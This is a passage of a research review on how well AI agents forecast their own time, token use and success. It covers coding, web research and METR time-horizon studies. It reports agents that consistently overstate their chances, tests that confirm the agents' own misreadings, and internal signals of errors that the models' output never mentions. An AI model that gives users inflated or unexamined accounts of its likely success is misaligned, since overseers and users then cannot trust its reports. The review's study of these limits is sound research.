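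Garikaparthi's closest experiment varied how much GPT-5 reasoned. The model's median estimate of its working time was 8.9 times too high at low reasoning effort and 3.8 times too high at high effort. He attributes the improvement to the runs taking longer, which brought the actual times closer to the model's human-scale estimates. This suggests that GPT-5 didn't properly allow for its own reasoning time, but the experiment didn't vary the speed of the hardware.

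Re-reading context could also make the token and time forecasts differ. An agent that didn't account for re-reading would underestimate tokens much more than time, because caching keeps the extra time small. Consistent with this, Bai and colleagues found that agents underestimated input tokens the most. But the agents underestimated output tokens too, and Lin and colleagues excluded re-reading from their token counts, so it can't be the whole explanation.

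Agents may also stop sooner than they expected to. Sol often stopped after about half an hour on ProgramBench, almost regardless of the program, so a time forecast that assumed a thorough job would be too high. But stopping early also uses fewer tokens, so it can't explain why token forecasts are too low.

In a more direct test, researchers would ask one agent for both forecasts before the same runs, then repeat the runs at a different serving speed. Some providers sell faster and slower versions of the same model, so this should be feasible. If the actual times changed but the forecasts in minutes stayed the same, even after the researchers told the agent its speed, the agent was not using that speed to estimate time.

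Until then, a user with records of past runs should correct the two forecasts separately, because adding a safety margin to both would make the time forecast worse. Some evidence suggests that feedback helps. After Garikaparthi told GPT-5 how far off one of its estimates had been, its average overestimate fell from 13.2 times on five tasks to 2.3 times on five others. The second set may have been easier to estimate, and individual estimates were still off by a factor of two to four.

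## Confidence reports: predicting success before, during and after a task

Agents usually overestimate their chance of success when asked before, during or after a task. Whether their estimates become more accurate as they work depends on the kind of task, the model and the wording of the question.

### Before the start

Barkan and colleagues first tested single-step tasks. They asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families how likely they were to solve each of 1,140 short Python problems, then had them attempt the problems in a separate session. They turned off hidden reasoning because a model that reasons before answering could solve the problem before estimating its chances. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most were better than chance at distinguishing the problems they would solve from those they would fail. More capable Claude models were less overconfident and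 seemed better at making this distinction. The Llama and GPT families showed no such trend.

A second experiment tested whether models predict their success better after experiencing failure. Each model received nine programming contracts in a row and could accept or decline each one. A correct program earned $1, a wrong one cost $1, and the results of earlier contracts stayed in the model's context. Half the problems were ones every model had solved, and half were ones every model had failed. A model that accepted every contract would earn nothing on average, while one with perfect foresight would earn 50 cents per contract. Over 512 sequences, every model stayed overconfident. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its estimates and made almost no profit. Claude Sonnet 3.5 lowered its estimates only modestly, but by the fifth contract it was accepting about half of the contracts, and its profit rose.

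Sonnet ranked the contracts somewhat better than chance from the start, and its ranking did not improve during this experiment. The ranking became useful once the model began turning down the contracts it was less sure of. The models' decisions also closely matched their stated probabilities, so these probabilities seem to reflect something the models act on.

Kaddour and colleagues found much larger errors on longer coding work. They used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, where a typical fix changes about a hundred lines across four files. Before each run, a separate agent built on the same model read the code and predicted the chance of success. GPT-5.2-Codex predicted a 70% chance on average and solved 35% of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 predicted 64% and solved 27%, and Gemini 3 Pro predicted 99% and solved 22%.

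### While the agent is coding

Barkan and colleagues tested whether forecasts of success improve during a run. They gave 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified to five OpenAI and five Claude models, some of which were the same model at different reasoning settings. Each agent could make 70 tool calls per task. After every call, it saw how many calls it had used and estimated the probability that it would fix the problem with the calls it had left. The researchers told the agents that they would judge the accuracy of these estimates rather than the fixes.

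The Claude Sonnet models all grew more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o, the weakest model, became much less overconfident. The Sonnet models' AUROC rose in the early steps and then fell below its starting value. AUROC rose for the OpenAI models as they worked, except for GPT-5.1 at medium reasoning effort. Reasoning models did no better than the others.

Barkan and colleagues attribute the rise and fall to confidence growing at two speeds. The Sonnet models gained confidence quickly on tasks they would eventually solve, which separated those tasks from the rest, and more slowly on tasks they would fail. For example, confidence might start at 70% on a task the model will solve and 65% on one it will fail. By the tenth call the estimates are 90% and 70%, and by the fortieth they are 92% and 93%. Average confidence rises throughout, but by the fortieth call the task the model will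 fail is wrongly ranked above the one it will solve.

When an agent submitted its fix early, the researchers carried its last estimate forward to the later steps. The AUROC at every step therefore covers the same tasks, and any late decline must come from the runs still in progress. Those were probably the harder ones, where the agent kept producing reasons to expect success.

A coding agent's own tests may supply many of those reasons. *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build features in stages, compared the agents' tests with hidden ones. In comparable stages, the code passed the hidden tests 52.9% of the time when the agent's final test had passed and 47.9% when it had failed. After a failed stage, the agents usually missed the earlier error, and the code passed the hidden tests in only 24.5% of the stages where the agent's final test had passed.

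*Multi-step SWE* (2026) gives one reason, which is that agents write tests from their own reading of the specification, so the tests confirm a misreading instead of exposing it. One of the study's tasks involved TLS, the protocol that secures web connections. In a failing run, Gemini 4 Argon tested its code only against OpenSSL, a widely used implementation. In a successful run, Claude Opus 5.5 built an independent set of conformance tests and fixed the bugs it found. Neither benchmark had agents report their confidence as a percentage, so the link with the Sonnet models' rising confidence is a plausible guess. Tests that repeat an agent's misreading would also help explain why the models Lin and colleagues tested seldom answered "impossible" until late in a failing run.

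Kaddour and colleagues found the opposite trend on SWE-bench Pro, where confidence fell as the work went on. The table gives the average forecast at each point, with the AUROC in brackets.

| Model and success rate | Before | 25% through | 50% through | 75% through | Finished fix | Finished fix, looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex, 35% | 70% (0.62) | 67% (0.53) | 63% (0.51) | 47% (0.53) | 73% (0.58) | 61% (0.55) |
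| Gemini 3 Pro, 22% | 99% (0.53) | 87% (0.49) | 80% (0.64) | 67% (0.64) | 77% (0.51) | 62% (0.57) |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 27% | 64% (0.64) | 58% (0.62) | 37% (0.52) | 17% (0.52) | 61% (0.55) | 47% (0.64) |

Kaddour and colleagues call this "cold feet". As average confidence fell, it moved closer to the true success rates, but the drop was mostly uninformative because it occurred in successful and failing runs alike. Claude's confidence fell more on runs that succeeded (46 points on average) than on runs that failed (38 points).

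### Reviewing a finished fix

Confidence rose again once the work was done, from 17% to 61% for Claude. The reviewing agent saw the finished fix and the changed code, but not the record of how the work had gone. The tidy result seems to have raised its estimate. In one case, the agent that looked at the task beforehand gave a 45% chance of success because the fix depended on an exact setting name that it couldn't check. The reviewing agent read a sensible-looking fix and gave 82%, but the fix failed.

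Gemini had the widest gap after finishing the work, with an average forecast of 77% against a success rate of 22%. Most of its estimates were close to 100% whether or not the fix worked, so a user could learn almost nothing from them. For all three models, AUROC was slightly higher for forecasts made before starting than for those made in this ordinary review, but with only 100 tasks, none of these differences is statistically significant on its own.

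Asking the reviewer to look for bugs before giving its estimate reduced overconfidence by 13 to 15 points. The share of failed fixes given an estimate of at least 70% fell from 72% to 45%. One failed fix added a book identifier to the list of fields that a search would fetch. The ordinary reviewer gave it an 85% chance of success. The reviewer told to look for bugs noticed that a later function would still leave the identifier out of the results, and gave it 25%.

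The sceptical bug-hunting prompt lowered GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates almost equally, by 11 points on working fixes and 12 on failed ones. A standard statistical correction that maps stated percentages to observed success rates calibrated GPT's ordinary reviews better than the bug hunt did. The estimates fell more on failed fixes than on working ones for Gemini (18 points against 5) and Claude (16 against 8), so the bug hunt may have added real information about which fixes worked. However, those differences could be due to chance, and the bug hunt cost more than twice as much as an ordinary review.

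Reviewing finished work does help some agents. In Barkan and colleagues' experiment, several Sonnet models ranked their tasks significantly better when they reflected on a fix they had just submitted. Those agents had done the work themselves and still had the record of it.

### Research tasks and path switching

Forecasts made midway look weakest on research tasks. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested five open-weight models with 27 billion to a trillion parameters. (This study is separate from the two simulation studies whose first authors are also named Li.) They used 646 questions from BrowseComp, its Chinese counterpart BrowseComp-zh, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. Each model tried every question eight times, with up to 80 searches and page visits per run, and reported its confidence from 0 to 100 with each search or visit.

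At the end of a run, stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones well, with an average AUROC of 0.85. The average was at most 0.60 halfway through the run and still below 0.70 when the run was 90% complete. Measures based on the probabilities that a model gave its own words did worse. Taking the lowest confidence so far raised the halfway figure only to 0.62, and combining five measures didn't help.

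Li and colleagues propose path switching as the explanation, in which an agent abandons one line of search for another. In one run, the agent had to name a headmaster who taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. It first searched for headmasters who became ambassadors, reporting confidence of 70% and then 65%. It then dropped that search, looked for headmasters who had taught a future laureate, and combined the clues to find the right man. Its early confidence reports were for searches that had no bearing on the final answer.

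Agents often switch approaches. The researchers searched the records for phrases such as "let me try a different approach" and found at least one switch in 87% of runs on BrowseComp, 70% on BrowseComp-zh and 37% on Humanity's Last Exam. A manual check showed that this method missed about a quarter of the switches but almost never reported a false one.

If switching causes the poor forecasts, confidence should predict the outcome better after the last switch than before it, and it did. The correlation between confidence and correctness stayed below 0.15 in the five steps before the last switch and rose to between 0.3 and 0.5 by the fifth step after it. Hard questions might cause both more switching and worse forecasts, so the researchers also split one model's BrowseComp questions into three groups by difficulty. In all three, AUROC was between 0.49 and 0.57 just before the last switch and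 between 0.74 and 0.82 five steps later.

The fifth step after the last switch is also closer to the end of the run, which weakens this comparison. Confidence might improve late in a run for some other reason, such as the agent finding a page that confirms the answer, and the figures would look much the same. Comparing runs of equal length with and without switches would be a better test.

A comparison with coding gives the theory mixed support. On TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, GLM-4.7's AUROC partway through was between 0.66 and 0.72, against 0.56 to 0.62 on the research questions. Li and colleagues argue that commands change files, which makes it costly to change direction, and they found fewer switches there than on BrowseComp. But runs on Humanity's Last Exam switched even less often, 1.3 times on average against 2.1 on TerminalBench, and early confidence was weak there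 too. (The AUROC figures for research leave out runs shorter than eleven steps, so the remaining exam runs may have switched more often than this average.)

The wording of the question probably matters as well. The main prompt asked how likely the current step was to find useful information, not how likely the run was to succeed. As a check, the researchers tried two other wordings with one model and saw the same late rise, but both asked whether continuing along the current path would lead to the right answer. Suppose that path has a 20% chance and the agent can try three others at 30% each. The correct answer to the question is 20%, but the agent's chance of eventually succeeding is 1 − 0.8 × 0.7³, or 73%. An agent that expects to switch paths could therefore give accurate answers that predict the final outcome badly.

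The record of the run contained some of the missing information. A newer model, GLM-5.1, checked GLM-4.7's BrowseComp runs for repeated failed searches. Halfway through the runs, this check predicted success with an AUROC of 0.68, compared with 0.56 for GLM-4.7's own confidence. At the end, GLM-4.7's confidence predicted success better, with an AUROC of 0.93 compared with 0.81 for the check.

### Retrying at the end or interrupting midway

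Li and colleagues then compared two existing ways of acting on low confidence, using two models on all three sets of questions. In the first, AUQ, the agent pauses whenever its confidence falls below 80% and reflects on its plan until its confidence recovers or it runs out of steps. In the second, BrowseConf-Neg, the agent finishes its run and, if its final confidence is below 90%, starts again from scratch with a note that its previous answer was probably wrong. It can make up to ten attempts.

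Retrying produced more correct answers in all six combinations of model and question set, for a similar average number of steps (counting reflections and repeated attempts). Accuracy kept rising with each additional attempt.

The quality of the signal explains a good part of this. If 62 of 100 runs fail, the average rate in the study, then at the reported rates, flagging runs with final confidence below 90% would pick out about 54, of which 47 failed. Using the same threshold halfway through would flag and interrupt about 93 runs.

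The two methods differ in context as well as timing. A retry starts with a clean context and a hint about which answer to avoid, while a reflecting agent keeps its old context and possibly its old assumptions. The experiment therefore shows only that this kind of retry works better than this kind of reflection. It did not test abandoning a run midway and starting again.

*Continue or Restart?* (Srinivasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) replayed 147,002 recorded runs on coding tasks to test whether it helps to stop a run early and restart the task. It used monitors trained on past runs, rather than the agents' stated confidence, to decide when to stop. In a typical case, the monitor could stop a run after 20,000 tokens and give the rest of a 75,000-token budget to a new attempt. Letting the first run continue solved more tasks at a lower average cost in 216 of the 224 combinations of budget and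 stopping rule. Restarting discards the exploration the agent has already done, and some of the stopped runs would have succeeded.

Stopping the runs the monitors chose still beat stopping the same share at random, by up to two percentage points. Almost all of that advantage came from letting runs on easy tasks continue. When Srinivasan and colleagues compared attempts at the same task, the monitors ranked successful attempts above failed ones no more reliably than chance.

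### Hard tasks and failing attempts

A forecaster can get a high AUROC by recognizing hard tasks, even if it can't tell whether a particular attempt is going wrong. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, give an example with two real coding tasks. An agent tried each task ten times, solving the first nine times and the second once. A forecaster that gives every attempt its task's success rate, 90% or 10%, scores an AUROC of 0.90 across the twenty attempts without looking at any of them. Within each task its AUROC is 0.50, because all ten attempts get the same forecast.

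In the larger collections of runs that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues studied, more than 99.9% of the pairs used to calculate the usual AUROC compare runs from different tasks or different agents. When runs of the same task were compared, monitors had an AUROC of only 0.50 to 0.55 early in a run. This within-task AUROC rose from 0.52 after two turns to 0.65 after twenty for one set of Llama agents, but stayed at chance for a stronger Qwen coding agent. In replays on one set of coding tasks, stopping runs early became worthwhile only when the AUROC reached around 0.84 to 0.93. Using forecasts to choose which tasks to spend tokens on worked better than using them to stop runs early.

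These results change how the confidence studies should be interpreted. Barkan and colleagues and Kaddour and colleagues scored one run per task for each model, so every pair in their AUROCs compares runs on two different tasks. Their figures measure how well agents recognize tasks they can't do, but can't show whether an agent notices that an attempt has gone wrong. Li and colleagues had eight attempts per question but pooled them. Their split by difficulty partly corrects for this, and within each group AUROC still reached 0.74 to 0.82 late in the run. Late confidence therefore probably contains information about the attempt itself.

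### Training confidence on real outcomes

Models learn to state a confidence without necessarily learning how their own long tasks turn out. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained for this directly. The agent, a small model called Qwen2.5-7B, attempted each task six times and gave the probability of eventual success at every step. When an attempt ended, each of its steps earned a reward of

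1 − (*c* − *Y*)²,

where *c* is the stated probability and *Y* is 1 for success and 0 for failure. This is the Brier score turned into a reward, and on average it is highest when *c* equals the true chance. If that chance is 30%, saying 30% earns 0.79 on average and saying 90% earns 0.43. The agent also earned a reward for succeeding, and smaller ones for readable answers and for not bunching its estimates together.

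The main test was ALFWorld, a text game of household chores. The agent succeeded about 20% of the time both before and after training. Over the first three steps, training raised AUROC from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79, depending on the version of the reward. At the first step, before the agent had seen the result of any action, AUROC rose from 0.56 to between 0.64 and 0.70. Among the 10% of early steps where the agent was most confident, the success rate rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%.

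Calibration seemed to improve even more. The average gap between stated confidence and the actual success rate, measured within bands of similar confidence, fell from 42 percentage points to between 5 and 12. But Hathidara points out that much of this improvement came from learning that success is rare. Average stated confidence dropped from 48% to between 8% and 16%. Giving the overall success rate as the forecast for every task would also leave almost no gap.

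The gain in ranking on ALFWorld came from the agent learning to recognize sooner which chores it would fail. It showed no improvement at telling good attempts from bad ones at the same chore, but only 15 to 20 chores had both successes and failures, so a small improvement could have gone unnoticed. In a second game, TextWorld, the within-task AUROC for the first three steps rose only from 0.48 to 0.51, while an agent trained only to format its answers scored 0.52. In a simulated shop, the agent succeeded too rarely for within-task ranking to be measured.

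This gain in early warning doesn't overturn the result on research tasks. The untrained agent's AUROC over the first three steps in ALFWorld was already 0.69, while the average halfway through the research questions was at most 0.60, which suggests that outcomes in the game are easier to predict. Nobody has reported the same training on long web research. Even if it worked there, the ALFWorld evidence suggests that it would do more to help an agent decline hopeless questions than to help it notice a failing search.

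### Signals inside the model

A model's internal activity can reveal errors that its stated confidence does not reflect. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) gave small Qwen and Llama models chains of two to four arithmetic problems and secretly replaced one earlier answer with a wrong one. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier of the model's internal activations, to detect the planted error. The probe's AUROC was above 0.98 for every model, and it also worked well on kinds of error absent from its training data.

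Almost nothing in the models' written output indicated this, and the standard versions never expressed doubt. When the researchers asked for confidence scores, the scores clustered at the top and bottom of the scale, and the models were wrong about as often when they gave high scores as when they gave low ones.

The probe did no better than chance at predicting whether the final answer would be wrong (AUROCs of 0.47 to 0.53), because it fired on nearly every chain with a planted error, including those where the model recovered. When the model redid the corrupted step, the probe fired much less often, but accuracy hardly improved. The probe was most successful when the model wrote several continuations and kept the one that looked least like an error. For Llama-3.1-8B, this corrected four answers and spoiled none, which is encouraging, but four is a very small number.

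Short arithmetic chains differ greatly from an agent's work, and the results from coding agents are less promising. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues trained probes on the internal activations of open models partway through coding runs, and early on they also found little that separated successful from failed attempts at the same task. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) found that probes consistently beat stated confidence on single questions. But *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) found that a confidence probe was more likely to miss failures caused by a lack of ability than near misses. A user would most want a warning when an agent attempts something beyond its ability.

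### Why the studies disagree

The three studies that followed confidence through a run asked different questions of different forecasters.

| Study | Tasks | Who gives the estimate | What the question is about | Average confidence | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barkan and colleagues | SWE-bench Verified | the working agent | fixing the problem with the remaining calls | rises for Sonnet models, falls much only for GPT-4o | rises then falls for Sonnet models, rises for most OpenAI models |
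| Kaddour and colleagues | SWE-bench Pro | a separate agent on the same model | the agent's chance of success, given its progress and any confusion | falls during the work, jumps at the end | rises for Gemini, flat for GPT, falls for Claude |
| Li and colleagues | web research | the working agent | the value of the current step | 77% halfway, 65% at the end | at most 0.60 halfway, 0.85 at the end |

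The sharpest conflict is between Claude Sonnet's rising confidence and Claude Opus 4.5's fall from 58% to 17%. The tasks and models differ, but the prompts are the more likely cause. Kaddour and colleagues told the forecaster to look for signs of confusion in someone else's unfinished work, which encourages doubt. Such choices had a large effect on Opus's confidence in their own results, moving it by 44 points between reading a run three-quarters of the way through and reading the finished fix, and by another 14 when Opus was told to look for bugs.

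Barkan and colleagues gave their Sonnet and OpenAI models the same tasks and questions, so the difference between them must come from the models rather than the prompts. Task type matters too, since GLM-4.7 gave more useful early estimates on command-line work than on web research. Oh and colleagues found that, in customer service, GPT-4.1's average confidence over a conversation predicted success better in telecoms (AUROC 0.69) than in retail (0.58). They argue that a growing context inflates stated confidence. That fits the Sonnet models, but in the other two studies confidence fell as the context grew.

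Separating ranking from calibration resolves some of the disagreement. Between the quarter and halfway marks, Opus's average forecast went from 31 points above its true success rate to 10 points above, but its ranking of tasks worsened, with AUROC falling from 0.62 to 0.52. Most of the OpenAI models that Barkan and colleagues tested ranked tasks better as they worked but stayed about as overconfident.

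## Failure rates by task length: is each step equally risky?

An agent can also calculate its chance of success without relying on its own confidence. Suppose each step succeeds with probability *p*, the job takes *n* steps, and one failed step ruins it. The chance of finishing is then *p*ⁿ. At *p* = 0.99, the chance of finishing a seventy-step job is 0.495, so the agent will fail about half of such jobs.

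This forecast is very sensitive to *p*. Over 200 steps, a reliability of 0.99 gives a 13% chance of success and 0.995 gives 37%. An agent needs a record of roughly a thousand steps to tell those two reliabilities apart, because even at 0.99 it makes only about ten mistakes per thousand steps. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) points out that, by the same arithmetic, small gains in step accuracy greatly increase the length of task a model can finish. The length at which half the jobs succeed is roughly 0.69/(1 − *p*) steps, so going from 0.99 to 0.999 raises it from about 70 steps to about 690.

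Mistakes that the agent notices and fixes don't count as failures here. If it makes a mistake on 1% of steps but fixes four out of five, only 0.2% of steps cause a failure, and the task length at which it succeeds half the time rises from about 70 steps to about 350.

### The half-life model

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, gives a continuous version. If *T* is the task length at which half the attempts succeed, the chance of success at length *t* is

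2^(−*t*/*T*).

This formula has the same form as the law of radioactive decay, with *T* as the half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. We don't need to decide what counts as a step, because one sixty-minute task carries the same risk as six ten-minute tasks that must all succeed.

An agent with a half-life of *T* succeeds with probability *q* on tasks of length *T* × log₂(1/*q*). This length is about 0.32*T* for 80% success, 0.15*T* for 90% and 0.0145*T* for 99%. An agent with a two-hour half-life would complete 39-minute tasks about 80% of the time, but it would reach 99% only on tasks of about 1 minute 44 seconds.

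If the risk is constant, an agent's forecast should also rise as it works without making a fatal mistake. On a task of length *T*, its chance of success is 50% at the start, 71% at the halfway point and 84% at three quarters. But if the agent can't tell whether it has already made a fatal mistake, reaching the halfway point is no evidence that it will succeed, and its forecast should stay at 50%. The Claude Sonnet agents that grew more confident on failing coding tasks may have been raising their forecasts in this way without checking their earlier work.

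### What METR measures

Ord fitted his curve to data from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of the successful attempts, though for some tasks it uses estimates instead. It then runs an agent about six times on each task and fits a curve of success against the logarithm of human time. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which this curve crosses 50%.

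A two-hour horizon therefore describes tasks that take a person two hours, not how long the agent can run or how many steps it can take. METR says that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Repetition doesn't make a task longer, so a thousand separate one-hour problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. To forecast its success from its horizon, an agent would first have to estimate how long the job would take a person new to the project.

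Horizons have grown quickly. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts them at about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about twelve for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later. METR (2026) estimated that horizons have doubled every 131 days for models since 2023. By May 2026, METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published an update in November and concluded that capabilities are also getting harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the update added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer.

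Individual horizons are too uncertain to give a precise forecast. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which under the half-life formula implies a chance of between 21% and 88% of finishing a twelve-hour task. The human times are also uncertain. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) found that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction but barely change the doubling times.

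### Evidence that risk rises within a run

The half-life model assumes that a step is equally risky whatever happened before it. Sinha and colleagues tested something close to this by giving models the knowledge and the plan for a long task, so that they only had to carry it out. The models became more likely to make a mistake when the context contained their own earlier mistakes. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning and found that context length did not fully explain it. Larger models had the problem too. Reasoning before answering reduced it and also allowed models to carry out much longer tasks in a single turn.

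Self-conditioning matters only for jobs that can still succeed after an error. Suppose an agent errs on 1% of steps before its first error and 5% afterward. Over 100 steps it makes about 2.5 errors on average, compared with one if the rate had stayed at 1%. Its chance of a flawless run is 37% in both cases, because the higher rate begins only after the first error. So if one error ruins the job, *p*ⁿ still gives the right forecast. If errors can be repaired, an agent that discovers one should lower its forecast by more than the repair alone would justify, because it should also expect more errors.

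It is less clear how often current agents repair their mistakes. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) compared transcripts from an early GPT-4 agent and a newer one, and found that the newer agent was much better at adapting after a mistake instead of repeating the failed action. Results from the 2026 coding benchmarks described earlier are mixed. One agent fixed bugs that its own tests exposed, while others usually missed errors from earlier stages.

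A longer task can also make its early steps harder. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) had Qwen3-8B compute chains of numbers, multiplying each result by one listed number and adding another. Each chain had a 48-step version and a 24-step version that was exactly its first half. The first experiment ran both versions of 100 chains eight times each. The model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 short runs and 573 of 800 long ones. In a similar test, gpt-oss-20b's success rate on the first 48 steps was 31.5 percentage points lower when the task had 96 steps. In both models, the largest part of the drop came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, although these added only 144 tokens for Qwen.

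Risk also rose within the long runs. If it were constant, the chance of getting all 48 steps right would be the square of the chance of getting the first 24 right. For Qwen, it was about 50 points lower than that, and for gpt-oss-20b, over 96 steps, it was 13 points lower. When Zhao gave Qwen steps 25 to 48 as a new task, starting from the correct value after step 24, its error rate fell back to the level of a short task. The restart removed both the longer lists and the model's earlier reasoning, so the experiment doesn't show which of them had raised the error rate. The results are good evidence that the constant-risk assumption can be badly wrong, but weaker evidence about how it fails in a coding agent, because the tasks were arithmetic exercises with no tools and both models are small.

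*p*ⁿ often describes overall success rates well. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) fitted three shapes to 10,664 runs: steady decay by a constant factor, a straight line, and a threshold. Steady decay fitted best in 28 of the 36 combinations of model and task. In the rest, strong models stayed almost perfect up to a critical length and then dropped. The type of task affected the rate of decay almost as much as the model did, so an agent can't reuse one value of *p* across different types of task. Fitting better than a straight line and a threshold is a fairly easy test, and a slowly changing risk per step might pass it too.

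### Evidence that risk falls with length

METR's data seem to point the other way. A constant risk implies that the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, but Kwa and colleagues found that it was four to six times shorter. In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant-risk model after a new analysis of the data. The replacement adds one parameter, *k*:

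2^(−(*t*/*T*)ᵏ).

This is the half-life model when *k* = 1, and when *k* is below 1, the risk of failure per minute falls as the task goes on. Estimates of *k* clustered around 0.6 for agents, and the estimate for people was about 0.37.

*Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* offers a different explanation, in which no risk accumulates at all. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* treats length as a difficulty rating, like the rating of a chess opponent, so long tasks are simply stronger opponents. In its simplest version the chance of success is *T*/(*T* + *t*). All three formulas agree at the 50% horizon, here set at two hours, and separate on either side of it:

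| Model | 80% length | 99% length | Success on an 8-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant risk | 39 min | 1 min 44 s | 6% |
| Falling risk, *k* = 0.6 | 18 min | 6 s | 20% |
| Difficulty rating | 30 min | 1 min 13 s | 20% |

The 99% lengths differ by a factor of 17, and there isn't enough data to tell which is right. METR says that measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, all of them very short. Ord calls these high-reliability horizons "deeply uncertain". An agent therefore can't use its 50% horizon to promise near-certain success on a short task.

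The falling risk may come from mixing easy and hard tasks, even if the risk within each task is constant. Suppose an agent has a half-life of eight hours on half of all tasks (the easy ones) and thirty minutes on the other half (the hard ones). Its overall success rate then falls by 42% over the first hour of task length, but by only about 8% an hour between four and eight hours. Hard tasks account for nearly all the early failures, and almost all the successes at longer lengths are on easy tasks. Someone who fitted a single curve to all the tasks would wrongly conclude that the agent's risk of failure falls as it works through a task.

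Ord raised this possibility in a footnote to his 2025 paper. Zhao has now proved that when the 80% horizon is less than a quarter of the 50% horizon, as METR's figures mostly imply, a curve of the kind METR fits is compatible with a risk that falls, stays constant or rises within each task. Testing more tasks of the same kind would not show which is true, because each task has only one length.

Repeated runs of the same task can help, because they show how much tasks differ. Zhao's reanalysis of METR's repeated runs found no sign of falling risk and, for some of the strongest models, pointed towards rising risk. But when he used only the tasks that people had timed, the evidence of rising risk remained for three of the five strongest models in METR's older data set and for none of the ten in the newer one. The result also assumes that the opening of a long task is as easy as a short task,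 but that assumption failed in his own arithmetic experiments.

The time a task takes a human may not be a good measure of its risk for an AI agent. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) let the relation between human time and difficulty for AI take any smooth shape. They found that difficulty hardly rose between two-minute and thirty-minute tasks, then rose steadily for longer ones. If risk per minute were constant, an agent with a 90% chance of success on a three-minute task would have only a 35% chance (0.9^10) on a thirty-minute task, but nothing like that drop seems to happen. The half-life formula is a reasonable first guess only for tasks near an agent's horizon.

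### Failing more often and forecasting worse

These curves show how often agents fail, but not whether their forecasts get worse on long tasks. Outcomes are hardest to predict when the chance of success is near 50%, and easy to predict when an agent fails nearly every time.

The Brier score, where lower is better, quantifies this. If the true chance of success is *q* and the agent forecasts *q*, its average score is *q*(1 − *q*), which peaks at 0.25 when *q* is one half. The table applies this formula to an agent with constant risk and a two-hour half-life, and compares it with an agent that forecasts 70% for every task.

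| Task length | Chance of success | Score if calibrated | Score if it always says 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 99% | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 30 minutes | 84% | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| 2 hours | 50% | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| 8 hours | 6% | 0.06 | 0.47 |
| 16 hours | 0.4% | 0.004 | 0.49 |

The calibrated agent's forecasts get worse as tasks lengthen to two hours and then improve, until on sixteen-hour tasks it can predict failure with almost complete confidence. The other agent's forecasts keep getting worse. Both agents fail at the same rates, so the difference comes entirely from whether their confidence falls as tasks get longer. The agents in the confidence studies were more like the second agent, since most of them expected to succeed much more often than they did.

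Even when an agent has close to a 50% chance of success, much of the uncertainty may be avoidable. METR found that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, close to GPT-5's horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, the model succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Zhao reports that Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across METR's data. An agent's repeated runs of a task all ended the same way in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if each run had been an independent draw.

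A forecaster that knew only the length of GPT-5's tasks would say 50% each time and get a Brier score of 0.25. One that knew which third each task belonged to would score about 0.08, with an AUROC of 0.94, if the mixed third succeed half the time. When Kaddour and colleagues tested agents on SWE-bench Pro, the forecasts the agents made before starting work had AUROCs of only 0.53 to 0.64. The tasks were different and the models mostly newer, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that agents could forecast much better by learning which tasks they can't do, even if they can't predict how chance will affect a single run.

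An agent could predict almost perfectly that it will fail a long task and still have little idea how many tokens it will use before the run goes wrong. The agent in the table is almost certain to fail a sixteen-hour task, but under constant risk the fatal mistake is as likely to come in the first two hours' worth of work as in all the rest, and one time in eight it comes after more than six hours' worth.

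## Case reports: agents that misjudged their context or surroundings

Records of individual runs can show how a wrong forecast leads to a wrong action, which failure rates don't show. Developers have published several records of runs in which an agent misjudged the space left in its context or the state of its surroundings.

### Running out of room too early

In September 2025, the software company Cognition rebuilt its coding agent, Devin, around a new Anthropic model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Marcu (2025), in *Announcing Devin Agent Preview with Sonnet 4.5*, reports that the model raised Devin's planning performance by 18% and its score on Cognition's end-to-end tests by 12%. But the model managed its own work so differently from earlier models that Cognition had to rethink Devin's design.

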